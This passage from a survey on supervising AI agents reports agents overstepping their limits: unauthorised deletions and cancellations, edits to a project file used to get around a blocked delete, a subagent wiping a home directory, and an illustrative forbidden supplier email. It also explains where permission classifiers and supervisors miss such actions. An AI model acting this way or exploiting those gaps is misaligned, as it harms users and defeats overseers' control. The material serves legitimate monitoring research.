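*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test in which auto mode let through 81.0% of unauthorised actions, a much higher miss rate. The researchers wrote 128 requests for four maintenance jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The user's aim was always clear, but the limits on what the agent could change often weren't. Some requests named a single item, while others referred to "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets. An answer key listed the items the agent was allowed to change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something outside the key.

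Part of the difference from Anthropic's figure comes from actions that the classifier never reviewed. Of the 142 unauthorised changes, 51 were file edits inside the project, which belong to tier 2. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project file that listed the stored objects. Anthropic exempts such edits because a user can review them later, but this is less reassuring when the file controls a live system.

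Those edits explain only a small part of the gap. The classifier still missed 64 (70.3%) of the 91 unauthorised actions that did reach it, and it blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions it reviewed. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, such as two jobs with nearly the same name but different owners. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, and each was conspicuous enough for somebody to object. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly.

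In the harder cases, the classifier missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named one item and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, although the mix of jobs explains some of the difference. The classifier seems to respond more to the size of an action than to whether the user allowed it. For example, deleting many branches attracts attention, while deleting one colleague's branch looks routine. The test used simulated systems, one agent model and one run per request. Another model labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with 44 of the 50 labels sampled.

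### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a different boundary to decide what needs review. It normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses it can reach, and it asks for approval when an action would go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a separate Codex agent answers these requests. The user reviews them by default, and Auto-review is optional.

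Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review handled the other 720, each of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval. It approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It missed 9.7% of these, which is lower than Anthropic's 17% miss rate. But OpenAI measured its rate on constructed cases and Anthropic on real ones, so the lower rate doesn't establish that Auto-review is the better check.

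The reviewer receives more than Claude Code's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer path or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the current turn. A user can approve one denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it.

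Auto-review evaluates an action only when an agent requests permission to cross the boundary, so its coverage depends on where the user has set that boundary. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which a user asked Codex to clean up one project directory and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system. With that much access, the deletion crosses no boundary, so Auto-review would not evaluate it.

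### When the request leaves out the limits

A checker can approve a forbidden action because it judges badly or because nobody told it about the limit. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, separated these causes by running the same 128 maintenance requests in November 2026 on then-current versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents proposed 143 actions that the answer key did not allow. For 132 of them, neither the request nor any earlier tool result stated the rule that forbade the action. For example, a request to delete old experiment files might not specify whose files, while the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own.

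Ji and colleagues say their answer key mechanically applies the limits in each request, but if most of those limits were never written down, much of the 81% miss rate measures how well a checker guesses them. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and had the products' checkers judge the same recorded actions again.

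| Product | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The rows aren't a ranking of the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions and the samples are small. Claude Code's checker judged only 24 forbidden actions. It approved 13, 10 and 16 of them in three rounds on the original requests, which is a lot of variation for a permission decision.

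A stronger model didn't make up for the missing information. Codex's checker approved 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models were better at judging risk and intent. Both results can be true if a more powerful model is better at applying a limit but no better at discovering one that the user never mentioned.

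Some errors remained after the limits were made explicit. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and it approved 16 of them, usually because it considered the damage small or reversible. A checker could approve the supplier email for the same reason, since a single polite question does little visible harm. Other errors occurred because the checker lacked tool results. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only a number, and a checker that can't read the earlier search can't find out who owns the job.

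The added sentence also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues reran the full tasks with it, the three products proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports the reverse experiment, in which removing an explicit statement of scope raised Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour from 0.0% to 17.1%. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats excessive action on harmless tasks as a problem of authorisation because users rarely list what is off-limits. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, but real users will forget some.

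### Why everything looks authorised inside a subagent

Even a limit the user stated can be missing inside a subagent, where the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message. This replacement misled Task Shield about the task. It can also cause a classifier that relies on user messages for permission to misjudge what the user allowed.

This defeats the rule that an agent's own choices are unauthorised. Suppose an orchestrator decides by itself to clear out old supplier records and tells a subagent to delete them. In the main session, the deletion is the orchestrator's idea, but inside the subagent's session the same instruction looks like a direct request from the user.

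Auto mode therefore runs the classifier on the instruction before the subagent starts. Anthropic explains that at that point the instruction is still recognisable as an agent's choice, and the classifier can compare it with the user's messages. If the task looks unauthorised, the classifier can deny the delegation, and the subagent never runs. While the subagent works, each of its actions goes through the usual tiers. The current version also reviews messages between agents before delivering them.

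A second handoff check runs when the subagent finishes. The classifier reviews everything the subagent did and, in the current version, its final report. Anthropic added this check mainly for subagents that start with a harmless task and go wrong after reading planted instructions. If the classifier finds a problem, the orchestrator still receives the report, with a security warning at the top.

In the supplier example, "get delivery data" would probably pass the check at delegation, as it would pass Task Shield, because the instruction itself is harmless. If the orchestrator had written "email the suppliers for delivery data", the classifier could have compared that instruction with the manager's ban and blocked it.

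The subagent then proposes the email. Sending it requires an external tool, so the classifier reviews it, but the only user message in the subagent's session is "get delivery data". A strict classifier might block the email because that message doesn't mention writing to outsiders, while a more lenient one would allow it as an ordinary way to get data. Neither can apply the ban unless the manager also put it where the subagent's checks can reach it. A deny rule on the email tool would work, because auto mode applies the same rules to subagents as to the main session.

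When the subagent returns, its history shows an email to a supplier. If the classifier compares that history with the manager's original messages, it can identify the violation and attach a warning. The orchestrator could then tell the manager what happened and leave the third figure out of the table, but the supplier has already read the email.

### Passing permission down or checking against the source

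A system can also narrow each subagent's permissions as it delegates. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes digital credentials that an orchestrator can restrict, for example with a time limit or a permitted recipient, before passing them on. A subagent whose credential covers only the company's order records couldn't send the supplier email, even if it was instructed to. A system can instead ignore the chain of delegation and compare each action with the user's original request.

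Xu and colleagues tested single agents and teams of agents on 600 office tasks with no attackers. Each task mixed permitted preparation with actions that the user had reserved for later approval. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also had the tool to fax it. Single agents took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. Teams with one level of supervisors did so in 2.7% of tasks, and teams with three levels in 19.8%. The teams with more levels also had more agents and handoffs, so the levels alone may not explain the difference. Networks of equal agents stayed below 1% but finished fewer tasks.

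One defence checked every pending tool call against the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The other defence passed a policy down the chain of agents, and each handoff could narrow the policy but not widen it. It blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required and lowered task completion by up to 36.3 points, probably because no later agent can widen the policy again after a supervisor narrows it too far.

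For auto mode, this result suggests giving the classifier inside each subagent the user's own messages alongside the orchestrator's instruction.

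## Supervisor agents called in by simple rules

Task Shield calls a language model at every step, and auto mode calls one for every action outside its exempt tiers. Each call returns a verdict on an action. A supervisor agent also intervenes, by advising the working agent or correcting what that agent has read. This usually requires reading more of the run, so each call takes more computation.

Much of the expense comes from rereading. Suppose each step adds k tokens to the trajectory. A supervisor that rereads the whole trajectory after each of n steps reads this many tokens in total:

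k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) / 2

A supervisor that rereads the whole trajectory after every step would read about 1.3 million tokens over 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each, although the trajectory itself is only 50,000 tokens long. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but that discount doesn't cover what the supervisor writes. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests supervisors at checkpoints during a run, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 1,000 tokens per call and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 8,700. The two supervisors that prevented the most damage also wrote the most, so a cheaper consultation may prevent less damage.

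Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, had models judge all 56 actions of one coding run. GPT-5.4 did this twice, once with a little context and once with the whole run up to that action, at a total cost of $13.87. Its flags matched a human annotator's poorly. But three annotators given the same instructions also barely agreed with each other, and no action was flagged by all three. One labelled run is weak evidence about the models, but it does suggest that people may not agree on the right moment to intervene.

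Calling the supervisor on a schedule can save money. *LogAct* (2026) describes a supervisor that periodically read the logs of a coordinator and six subagents working on a large codebase. The team did 17% more work in a fixed time and used 41% fewer tokens, partly because the supervisor passed on fixes that each agent would otherwise have rediscovered. Another way to save money is to have ordinary software check the log for signs of trouble and call the supervisor only when it finds one.

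### How SupervisorAgent decides when to call the model

*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents SupervisorAgent, a supervisor for teams of agents that is called in by a filter made of simple rules. SupervisorAgent covers three kinds of interaction: between two agents, between an agent and a tool, and between an agent and its stored memory. An error can spread through any of them. For example, if one agent saves an invented fact to memory, every agent that reads it later may rely on it.

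After each step, the software collects the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and any error message. It then runs these checks in order, with no language model involved:

1. If a subagent has returned its final report, it calls the supervisor to condense the report.
2. If the step produced an error, it calls the supervisor to diagnose the error.
3. If the agent has completed another eight steps, or its last five tool calls were identical, it calls the supervisor to look for inefficiency.
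4. If the result is longer than 3,000 characters, it calls the supervisor to shorten it.

If none of these applies, the step passes without review. The numbers are the settings for GAIA, the main benchmark. The eight-step check runs on a schedule, whether or not the agent is being inefficient.

### What the supervisor reads and what it can do

Lin and colleagues define the supervisor's usual input as

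W = (N, Q_g, Q_l, T_l, S)

The supervisor gets the agent's name (N), the global task (Q_g), the agent's local task (Q_l), a trace of the agent's recent actions (T_l) and a summary of the agent's latest step (S). When checking for inefficiency, the supervisor also gets the trace of the whole team (T_g).

The global task is the most useful part for detecting drift. In the supplier case, Q_l would be "get delivery data", but Q_g would contain the manager's full request, including the ban. However, SupervisorAgent doesn't always use the global task. The prompt for shortening long results tells the model that it doesn't know the agent's goal, so that it won't discard details that might matter.

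The supervisor has four actions, and the reason for the call determines which ones it can use.

| Action | Effect | Available for |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The agent carries on | Inefficiency |
| Provide guidance | Adds a hint to the result the agent has just received | Errors, inefficiency |
| Correct the observation | Replaces the result with a cleaned or corrected version | Errors, long results, subagent reports |
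| Run a verification | Has another agent investigate and adds its findings | Errors |

The approve option matters because repetition can be productive. An agent that has read 10 of a table's 13 pages should probably finish. The prompt therefore instructs the supervisor to compare the effort of letting the agent continue with that of making it start again in another way. In one GAIA task, an agent was paging through an 82-page blog to find a story from a particular date. The supervisor told it to search for the date instead, and the team found the answer. The team without a supervisor failed, but it had searched a different brand's website, so the hint may explain only part of the difference.

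A supervisor can also get stuck repeatedly giving hints to an agent that doesn't respond, so SupervisorAgent allows at most two hints per subtask. None of its four actions blocks a tool call. The supervisor receives a step only after the tool has returned a result, so it could correct the supplier's figure but couldn't stop the email.

### Fewer tokens at the same accuracy

GAIA's questions require research, often with web searches and files, and have three levels of difficulty. Lin and colleagues added SupervisorAgent to a team built with the Smolagents framework, using GPT-4.1 throughout. Each cell shows the result without the supervisor, then with it.

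| GAIA level | Correct answers | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.26% → 62.26% | 299,000 → 258,000 (−13.48%) |
| 2 | 53.49% → 51.16% | 620,000 → 405,000 (−34.64%) |
| 3 | 19.23% → 26.92% | 691,000 → 489,000 (−29.23%) |
| All | 50.91% → 50.91% | 528,000 → 371,000 (−29.68%) |

The large percentage gain at level 3 corresponds to two more correct answers, and the loss at level 2 to two fewer. The token figures include the supervisor's own use, which was about 15% of the supervised team's total. The average task took 37% longer with the supervisor, 321 seconds instead of 234.

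Shortening long results accounted for most of this delay and about half of the token savings. Without it, the team took 236 seconds per task and saved 16% of its tokens. The hints for inefficient agents come closest to bringing an agent back to its task. Removing them lowered accuracy from 50.91% to 48.48%, or about four tasks, which is a small difference for runs that can vary by chance.

The experiment measured efficiency, using GAIA's scores for final answers along with token counts and time. It didn't measure how often the team drifted from the user's request or how often the supervisor noticed, so it gives no false-negative rate for drift.

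### Why plausible steps can pass the filter

In the supplier case, a search that finds no recent figure isn't an error. The tool calls differ from each other, the supplier's reply is short, and the subagent finishes in fewer than eight steps. The filter would therefore pass the email without calling the supervisor.

The subagent's report does trigger a call, and the supervisor can then see the manager's full request. But it is prompted to give a clean answer to the orchestrator's request, and it is only allowed to rewrite the report. A careful model might mention the email, or it might omit the email as irrelevant. The orchestrator would then get three figures with no sign of how the subagent obtained them.

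Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may trigger too rarely with stronger models, because it can miss their subtler logic errors. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* makes a similar criticism and trains a supervisor to recognise drift instead.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows this blind spot in a simulated customer-support desk. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs and tested a checker with eight fixed rules. The checker caught every refund issued without an eligibility check. But it caught none of the 50 cases where the agent looked up an order twice instead of reading the refund policy, because the second lookup was a valid call with a real order number. A fairly small language model, told to check each step, caught all 50 and flagged none of the 100 correct runs.

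Stricter rules cause false alarms. When Mohammadi added a rule requiring a fixed order of tools, it caught all 50 faults but also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent in which the original checker had found nothing wrong. A rule that sounds sensible can also be mistaken. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a rule for ending long runs that the developers switched off after finding that tasks with more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time.

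Rules can instead come from data. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 180 runs of a small coding agent to select seven rules about repeated failed actions, tool errors, and editing and testing. Their program scores each new run, starting at 1, and stops the run if the score reaches 100. With the published settings, the score rises by about 7% at each step where a rule matches and falls by about 23% at each step where none does. In 120 test runs, the program stopped 29 of the 98 that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, which saved 34% of the tokens. Even if a rule matched at every step, the score would take 73 steps to reach 100. The method therefore suits runs that go badly for a long time, but a single forbidden email would hardly change the score.

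### How LivePlan separates judging from advising

SupervisorAgent often asks one model to decide whether something is wrong and what the agent should do about it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, argue that these jobs conflict, because asking a model for corrective advice encourages it to find something to correct. In one of their examples, an adviser reviewed a coding agent every five steps. By step 10 the agent had found the faulty code, but the adviser wrongly concluded that it hadn't and told it to keep looking. The adviser gave useful advice about the repair five steps later, when the agent had already decided to stop.

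LivePlan uses fixed rules to judge the run and a model only to give advice. It supervises SWE-agent, a single agent that fixes reported bugs in software projects. The monitor keeps a graph of the run, in which each distinct action or thought is a node and arrows show what came next. An arrow back to an earlier node means the agent has repeated an action or thought. The monitor also records the sequence of phases, such as exploring the code, reproducing the bug, editing and testing. It derives ten signals from these two records.

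| Type | Signals | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Plan violation | Editing before locating the bug; finishing without an edit; submitting without testing | Block |
| Oscillation | Repeating the same reasoning without progress; repeating a loop of actions | Block |
| Stagnation | Staying too long in exploration, reproduction, editing or testing | Advise |
| Repeated action | Returning to an earlier action | Advise |

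LivePlan's monitor checks each action before it runs. If it finds no signal, the action runs. If it finds a non-blocking signal, the action runs and the agent receives advice afterwards. If it finds a blocking signal, the action doesn't run, and the agent receives advice and proposes another step. After five blocks in a row, LivePlan lets the next action through so that the run can't stall forever.

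A cooldown limits how often LivePlan consults the adviser model. If at least five steps have passed since the last consultation, the model gets the bug report, the recent steps, the previous advice and a stock message about the signal, and recommends one next step. Otherwise the agent gets only the stock message.

The stagnation signals apply after seven steps in one phase. In runs without LivePlan, the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps when the agent fixed the bug and 7.61 when it didn't. These averages are close, so some successful runs probably cross the threshold, which is a good reason to advise the agent instead of blocking it.

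Liu and colleagues call all ten signals behavioural drift, meaning a departure from common expectations about how a run should go. This differs from goal drift, because an agent could explore, edit and test in the right order while fixing something the user never mentioned. However, the plan-violation signals can detect some missing work, which Task Shield can't do. If an agent tries to submit a repair without testing it, the missing phase is enough to trigger a block.

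### Comparison with other kinds of advice

The main comparison includes LivePlan and three alternatives, tested on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of bug reports and other requests from real software projects. The first alternative is full replanning, using a method called SAGE, in which an adviser reads a completed run and writes a new plan for a second attempt. The second, fixed advice, keeps LivePlan's monitor but sends only stock messages. The third, periodic advice, drops the monitor and consults the adviser every five steps. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved.

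| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 21.76% | 13.17% | 52.50% |
| Full replanning | 18.79% | 18.18% | 50.38% |
| Fixed advice | 25.00% | 18.94% | 54.17% |
| Periodic advice | 28.79% | 26.14% | 54.54% |
| LivePlan | 34.09% | 28.41% | 57.95% |

Full replanning lowered success for two of the three agents. Its plans were very specific but often wrong, and the weaker agents followed them. One plan included an edit to a file that didn't exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for it. Across the three agents, full replanning turned 60 successes into failures, compared with 44 for periodic advice and 11 for LivePlan.

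LivePlan still consulted its adviser in 83% to 94% of runs, but the monitor reduced the number of interventions, for example from an average of 7.4 to 1.5 for MiniMax-M2.5. The adviser cost $0.01 to $0.06 per task. Total cost rose by more than that for DeepSeek-V3, from $0.05 to $0.15, because LivePlan discouraged it from skipping tests, which made its runs longer.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of separating judging from advising. Periodic advice differs from LivePlan in who judges the run and when the advice arrives, and it has no monitor to trigger blocks. LivePlan's lead over periodic advice also shrank when the researchers kept only tasks on which two unsupervised runs had the same outcome. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, LivePlan then solved 18.78% and periodic advice 18.31%, a difference of one task.

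The adviser was also always a stronger model than the agent. GPT-5.2-Codex advised DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini, and MiniMax-M3 advised MiniMax-M2.5. Liu and colleagues consider a stronger adviser necessary for useful advice, but didn't test an equally capable one. Fixed advice, which uses no adviser model, gained only 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points. Much of LivePlan's larger gain may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge of how to fix the bug.

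When LivePlan turned a success into a failure, the advice was nearly always right but the agent didn't follow it properly. In one case the adviser identified all five parts of the repair, and the agent later undid one of them. Advice also loses its effect over time. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a diagnosis before a second attempt and recorded when each agent first went against it. After five steps 71% were still following it, and by step 13 only about half were. This favours giving advice during the run. About three-quarters of the runs that LivePlan rescued received advice more than once.

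### From one coding agent to a team

LivePlan's check before each action would be useful in a team because it could stop a step that SupervisorAgent would only review afterwards. Repetition rules should also catch some delegation failures. For example, a monitor that covered the handoffs could detect the orchestrator's repeated requests to the blocked website in *Lost in Delegation*.

Liu and colleagues didn't test LivePlan on a team, and it isn't obvious how to build the graph for one. If each agent has its own graph, two subagents can do the same search without triggering a repetition signal, but if they share one, the monitor might flag legitimate parallel work as a loop. The designer also has to decide which agent receives the advice, because a hint to the subagent won't correct an orchestrator that keeps sending incomplete instructions.

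The phases are another obstacle, because a team comparing suppliers has no standard plan for the monitor to enforce, whereas bug fixing has a familiar sequence that SWE-agent's instructions already spell out. LivePlan does let developers add their own signals, so one could match any email addressed to a supplier, and LivePlan could then block the message before it was sent. But a person or a model would need to extract the ban from the manager's request and write the rule before the subagent started work.

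## Supervisor agents trained to recognise drift

Fixed rules can miss drift when each step looks sensible. Shen, Gong and colleagues therefore trained a supervisor, or "steering agent", on the effects of its own interventions (*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

They describe goal drift as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal. In one of their examples, an agent's first search identifies the actress it needs to answer a question, but the agent then runs three more searches about the same film. In a team, a verifier can drift by rejecting answers that are already good enough. The supplier email also fits, because "get delivery data" replaced the manager's full request. However, the experiments cover only question answering, where drift leads to wasted searches and wrong answers.

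### What the steering agent reads

The steering agent works alongside the other agents, whose models stay unchanged. When it supervises a single agent, it reads the question, the agent's history and the number of turns left. It can write a note that the agent sees only for its next action.

In a team, the supervisor agent reviews handoffs. It reads the user's task, the team's structure, the earlier handoffs and the pending one. It can let the pending handoff through, attach a note for the recipients, or return it to the sender with feedback.

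In the supplier case, the supervisor would review "get delivery data" with the manager's full request in its context, and could attach a note saying not to contact the suppliers. But if it let the instruction through, its next review would come after the subagent had sent the email, because it doesn't read the tool calls between handoffs.

### Deciding when to intervene

Before each possible intervention, the steering agent makes a quick judgement, which the researchers call the fast path. The prompt asks whether the current state is critical, meaning that an intervention on this handoff (or, for a single agent, the choice of its next action) would strongly influence the final outcome. The program reads the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" and turns them into a priority:

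z = log p(yes) − log p(no)

v = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is the log-odds of "yes" against "no", σ is the logistic function, and v is the priority, which lies between 0 and 1. The program then compares v with a threshold τ, which the operator sets:

P(intervene) = σ(logit(v) − logit(τ)), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other words. Then z = log 3 ≈ 1.10 and v = 0.75. If τ is 0.9, logit(τ) = log 9 ≈ 2.20, so the probability of intervening is σ(1.10 − 2.20) = 0.25. Because the threshold is soft, the steering agent still intervenes in a quarter of such cases, even though the priority is below the threshold. Lowering τ to 0.5 would raise the probability to 0.75 without retraining.

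If the program decides to intervene, the same model starts the slow path, reasoning at length before it writes the intervention. In the single-agent tests, the fast path took less than 0.3 seconds and the slow path about 30 seconds. At those speeds, the example with τ at 0.9 would take about 8 seconds per decision on average.

The slow path can't choose to do nothing. In a team, its prompt tells the model that it has already decided to intervene and should consider what is wrong with the submission or what the recipient needs to know. Liu and colleagues separated judging from advising in LivePlan to avoid this kind of pressure to find fault. *AdviSD* (2026) trains an adviser for single agents, and each time the adviser writes, it can decline to give advice.

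### Learning from restarted runs

People disagree about when a run needs intervention, so labels for drift are hard to collect. Shen and colleagues avoid them by restarting runs from intermediate states and comparing the results with and without steering:

1. The working agents attempt a question, and the program saves the states they pass through.
2. The program selects up to three saved states in each of two rounds. It usually takes those with the highest priority, but makes a quarter of its selections at random.
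3. The steering agent writes four different interventions for each selected state.
4. The program continues the run twice after each intervention, and twice without one.
5. It scores each final answer by its word overlap with the correct answer, or gives it 0 if the agents broke the required format.

This can take 60 continued runs for a single question. In the formulas below, R_j is the average score after intervention j, b is the average score without steering, and G is the number of interventions, here four. The effect of steering at a state is

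q = (1/G) Σ_j |R_j − b|

The fast path learns to rank states by q. If state i has a higher q than state k, the ranking loss for that pair is

L = −log σ(z_i − z_k)

This loss shrinks as the fast path's score for state i rises above its score for state k.

The slow path learns from the advantage of each intervention:

A_j = (R_j − mean(U)) / std(U), where U = {R_1, …, R_G, b}

The set U contains the average scores of all the interventions and of the unsteered runs, and std is their standard deviation. Training makes the reasoning and wording of intervention j more likely if A_j is positive and less likely if it is negative. This is a form of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that compares several attempts from the same starting point. The total loss adds the slow path's loss to the fast path's, and both update the same model.

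Training a monitor on the effects of interventions has an advantage over training it to predict failure, because a run can be likely to fail even when no available intervention would help. In *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), switching the training target from failure to intervention outcomes removed most of the loss caused by poor control decisions in a simulated household environment.

But q measures the size of the effect and ignores its direction. Suppose the unsteered runs average 0.8 and the four interventions average 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Every intervention made the result worse, yet q is 0.45, so the fast path is trained to give this state a high priority. The mean of all five scores is 0.44, so the slow path also receives a positive signal for the interventions that scored 0.6 and 0.5. The problem should shrink as the interventions improve, because a state where steering no longer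 changes the result has a low q. A signed measure would avoid the problem from the start.

### Steering compared with planning and final verification

The single-agent tests used Qwen3-8B as the steering agent and the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the working agent, which answered questions by searching a stored copy of Wikipedia. Shen and colleagues compared the steering agent with two other supervisors, one that wrote a plan before the first action and one that reviewed the submitted answer. All three supervisors used the same model and, in their trained versions, the same learning method. The researchers set the threshold so that the steering agent intervened about once per question.

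Without supervision, the agent scored 42.7 out of 100 and took 6.4 turns per question. The table shows averages over seven question sets, partly calculated from the individual scores.

| Supervision | Score, untrained | Score, trained | Turns, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 43.7 | 45.9 | 8.0 → 8.8 |
| Final verification | 41.6 | 44.9 | 7.8 → 6.8 |
| Steering | 44.5 | 49.4 | 6.5 → 6.2 |

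Trained steering had the highest score on all seven sets. Its lead held when another model graded the answers by meaning instead of exact wording, with a similar gain of 6.8 points against at most 2.4 for any alternative. Training the steering agent only to imitate interventions that had worked gained 1.4 points, slightly less than leaving it untrained.

The trained steering agent also helped models it hadn't supervised in training, raising Llama-3.1-8B's score from 33.1 to 48.9, for example. On GAIA, with live web search, it raised the original agent's accuracy from 16.8% to 23.8%. Letting it intervene as often as possible on the original question sets increased the gain from 6.7 to 17.1 points.

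Part of this large gain may come from the steering agent doing the task itself. It uses a stronger model than the agent it supervises and is prompted to name the exact search to run next. The comparison doesn't include Qwen3-8B answering the questions alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from recognising drift and how much from giving better search instructions. Untrained steering gained only 1.8 points, so the stronger model alone doesn't explain the gain, but training could have improved both abilities.

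### Steering a five-role team

In the team tests, a planner split each question between two searchers, a verifier checked their findings, and a summariser wrote the answer. The steering agent reviewed the handoffs. In one setting, the researchers adjusted the threshold with the aim of having it intervene at a quarter of the agents' turns. In the other, they forced it to intervene at every handoff.

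The table separates the four question sets that require several pieces of evidence from the three that usually require one. The two group averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Setting | Multi-step questions | Single-step questions | All seven sets | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35.8 | 51.5 | 42.5 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, quarter of turns | 37.0 | 47.3 | 41.4 | 13.5 |
| Trained, quarter of turns | 43.9 | 49.7 | 46.4 | 10.4 |
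| Untrained, every handoff | 35.0 | 35.8 | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| Trained, every handoff | 46.3 | 49.8 | 47.8 | 11.9 |

Untrained steering lowered the team's score by 1.04 points when applied at a quarter of turns and by 7.14 points when applied at every handoff. Almost all of the loss was on single-step questions, where steering at every handoff lowered the score by nearly 16 points. The team already answered these questions best, so there were more correct answers for an unnecessary objection to spoil.

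The untrained steering agent also added to its own workload, because whenever it rejected a handoff, the sender had to redo the work and submit it for another review. When it reviewed every handoff, it intervened an average of 10.2 times per question. At 30 seconds each, those interventions would add about five minutes to a question that might need only one search.

Trained steering gained 3.90 points when used at a quarter of turns and 5.34 when used at every handoff, with fewer interventions in both settings. All of the overall gain came from the multi-step questions. With steering at every handoff, scores fell from 48.7 to 45.2 on Natural Questions and from 46.0 to 43.2 on PopQA, but rose from 59.7 to 61.1 on TriviaQA. An operator whose users mostly ask simple questions could lose accuracy even with the trained version.

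Using a team also added little on these tasks. Without steering, the team scored about the same as the single agent and took more turns. With trained steering, the team scored 47.8 with six interventions per question, while the single agent scored 49.4 with about one.

### When correcting an agent makes it worse

Single-agent experiments help explain why supervision can do harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict failure from an agent's steps. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Its predictions scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on one question set fell from 64.0% to 38.5% even with the least harmful form of intervention. GLM-4.7's success rate did not fall in its best setting.

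Whether intervention helps depends on how many failures it repairs and how many successes it breaks:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention is predicted to change the success rate by pr − (1 − p)d, where p is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r is the share of those failures that it repairs, and d is the share of successes that it breaks. In a household simulation, the researchers estimated p at 89%, r at 12% and d at 56%, which gives a predicted gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. The best variant gained 2.8 points in the full test. If r and d stayed the same but only 40% of tasks failed without intervention, the same intervention would lower the success rate by about 29 points.

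Better prediction alone can't remove this harm. If Vasudev and colleagues had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, they would have gained just 4 to 8 points on the question set. Nearly all the harm on that set came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, when it had often already found the answer. Training the content of the intervention, as Shen and colleagues do, is more promising because it can raise r and lower d.

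Intervening less often can help too. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a learned controller lowered an agent's overall score by 0.07 when it intervened in 93% of cases, but raised the score by 0.03 when a stopping rule cut the intervention rate to 23%. Frequency can't fully explain when intervention helps, though, because the trained steering agent helped its team most when it intervened at every handoff.

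The formula also gives a reason for caution about steering stronger teams. The working agents in the steering experiments were small by late 2026 standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the team used only the 7-billion model. A team of frontier models would probably fail less often on such questions, so the steering agent would have fewer failures to repair and more successes to break. The steering agent transferred between small models, but that doesn't show whether it would help a team more capable than itself.

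### A reward that ignores the user's limits

The steering agent's reward depends only on the final answer and its format, not on whether the agents respected the user's constraints. If the manager's request were a training question, the run with the forbidden email would produce a complete table and score highly. A note that restored the ban would leave the third figure missing and could lower the score. Training would then discourage the intervention the manager would have wanted.

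Shen and colleagues' method could use a different reward, such as one that gives 0 to any run that breaks a stated constraint. That would require training tasks with constraints and a reliable way to check whether runs meet them. The published gains are in answer quality, so they don't show how often a trained steering agent would catch the email.

### Other trained supervisors for teams

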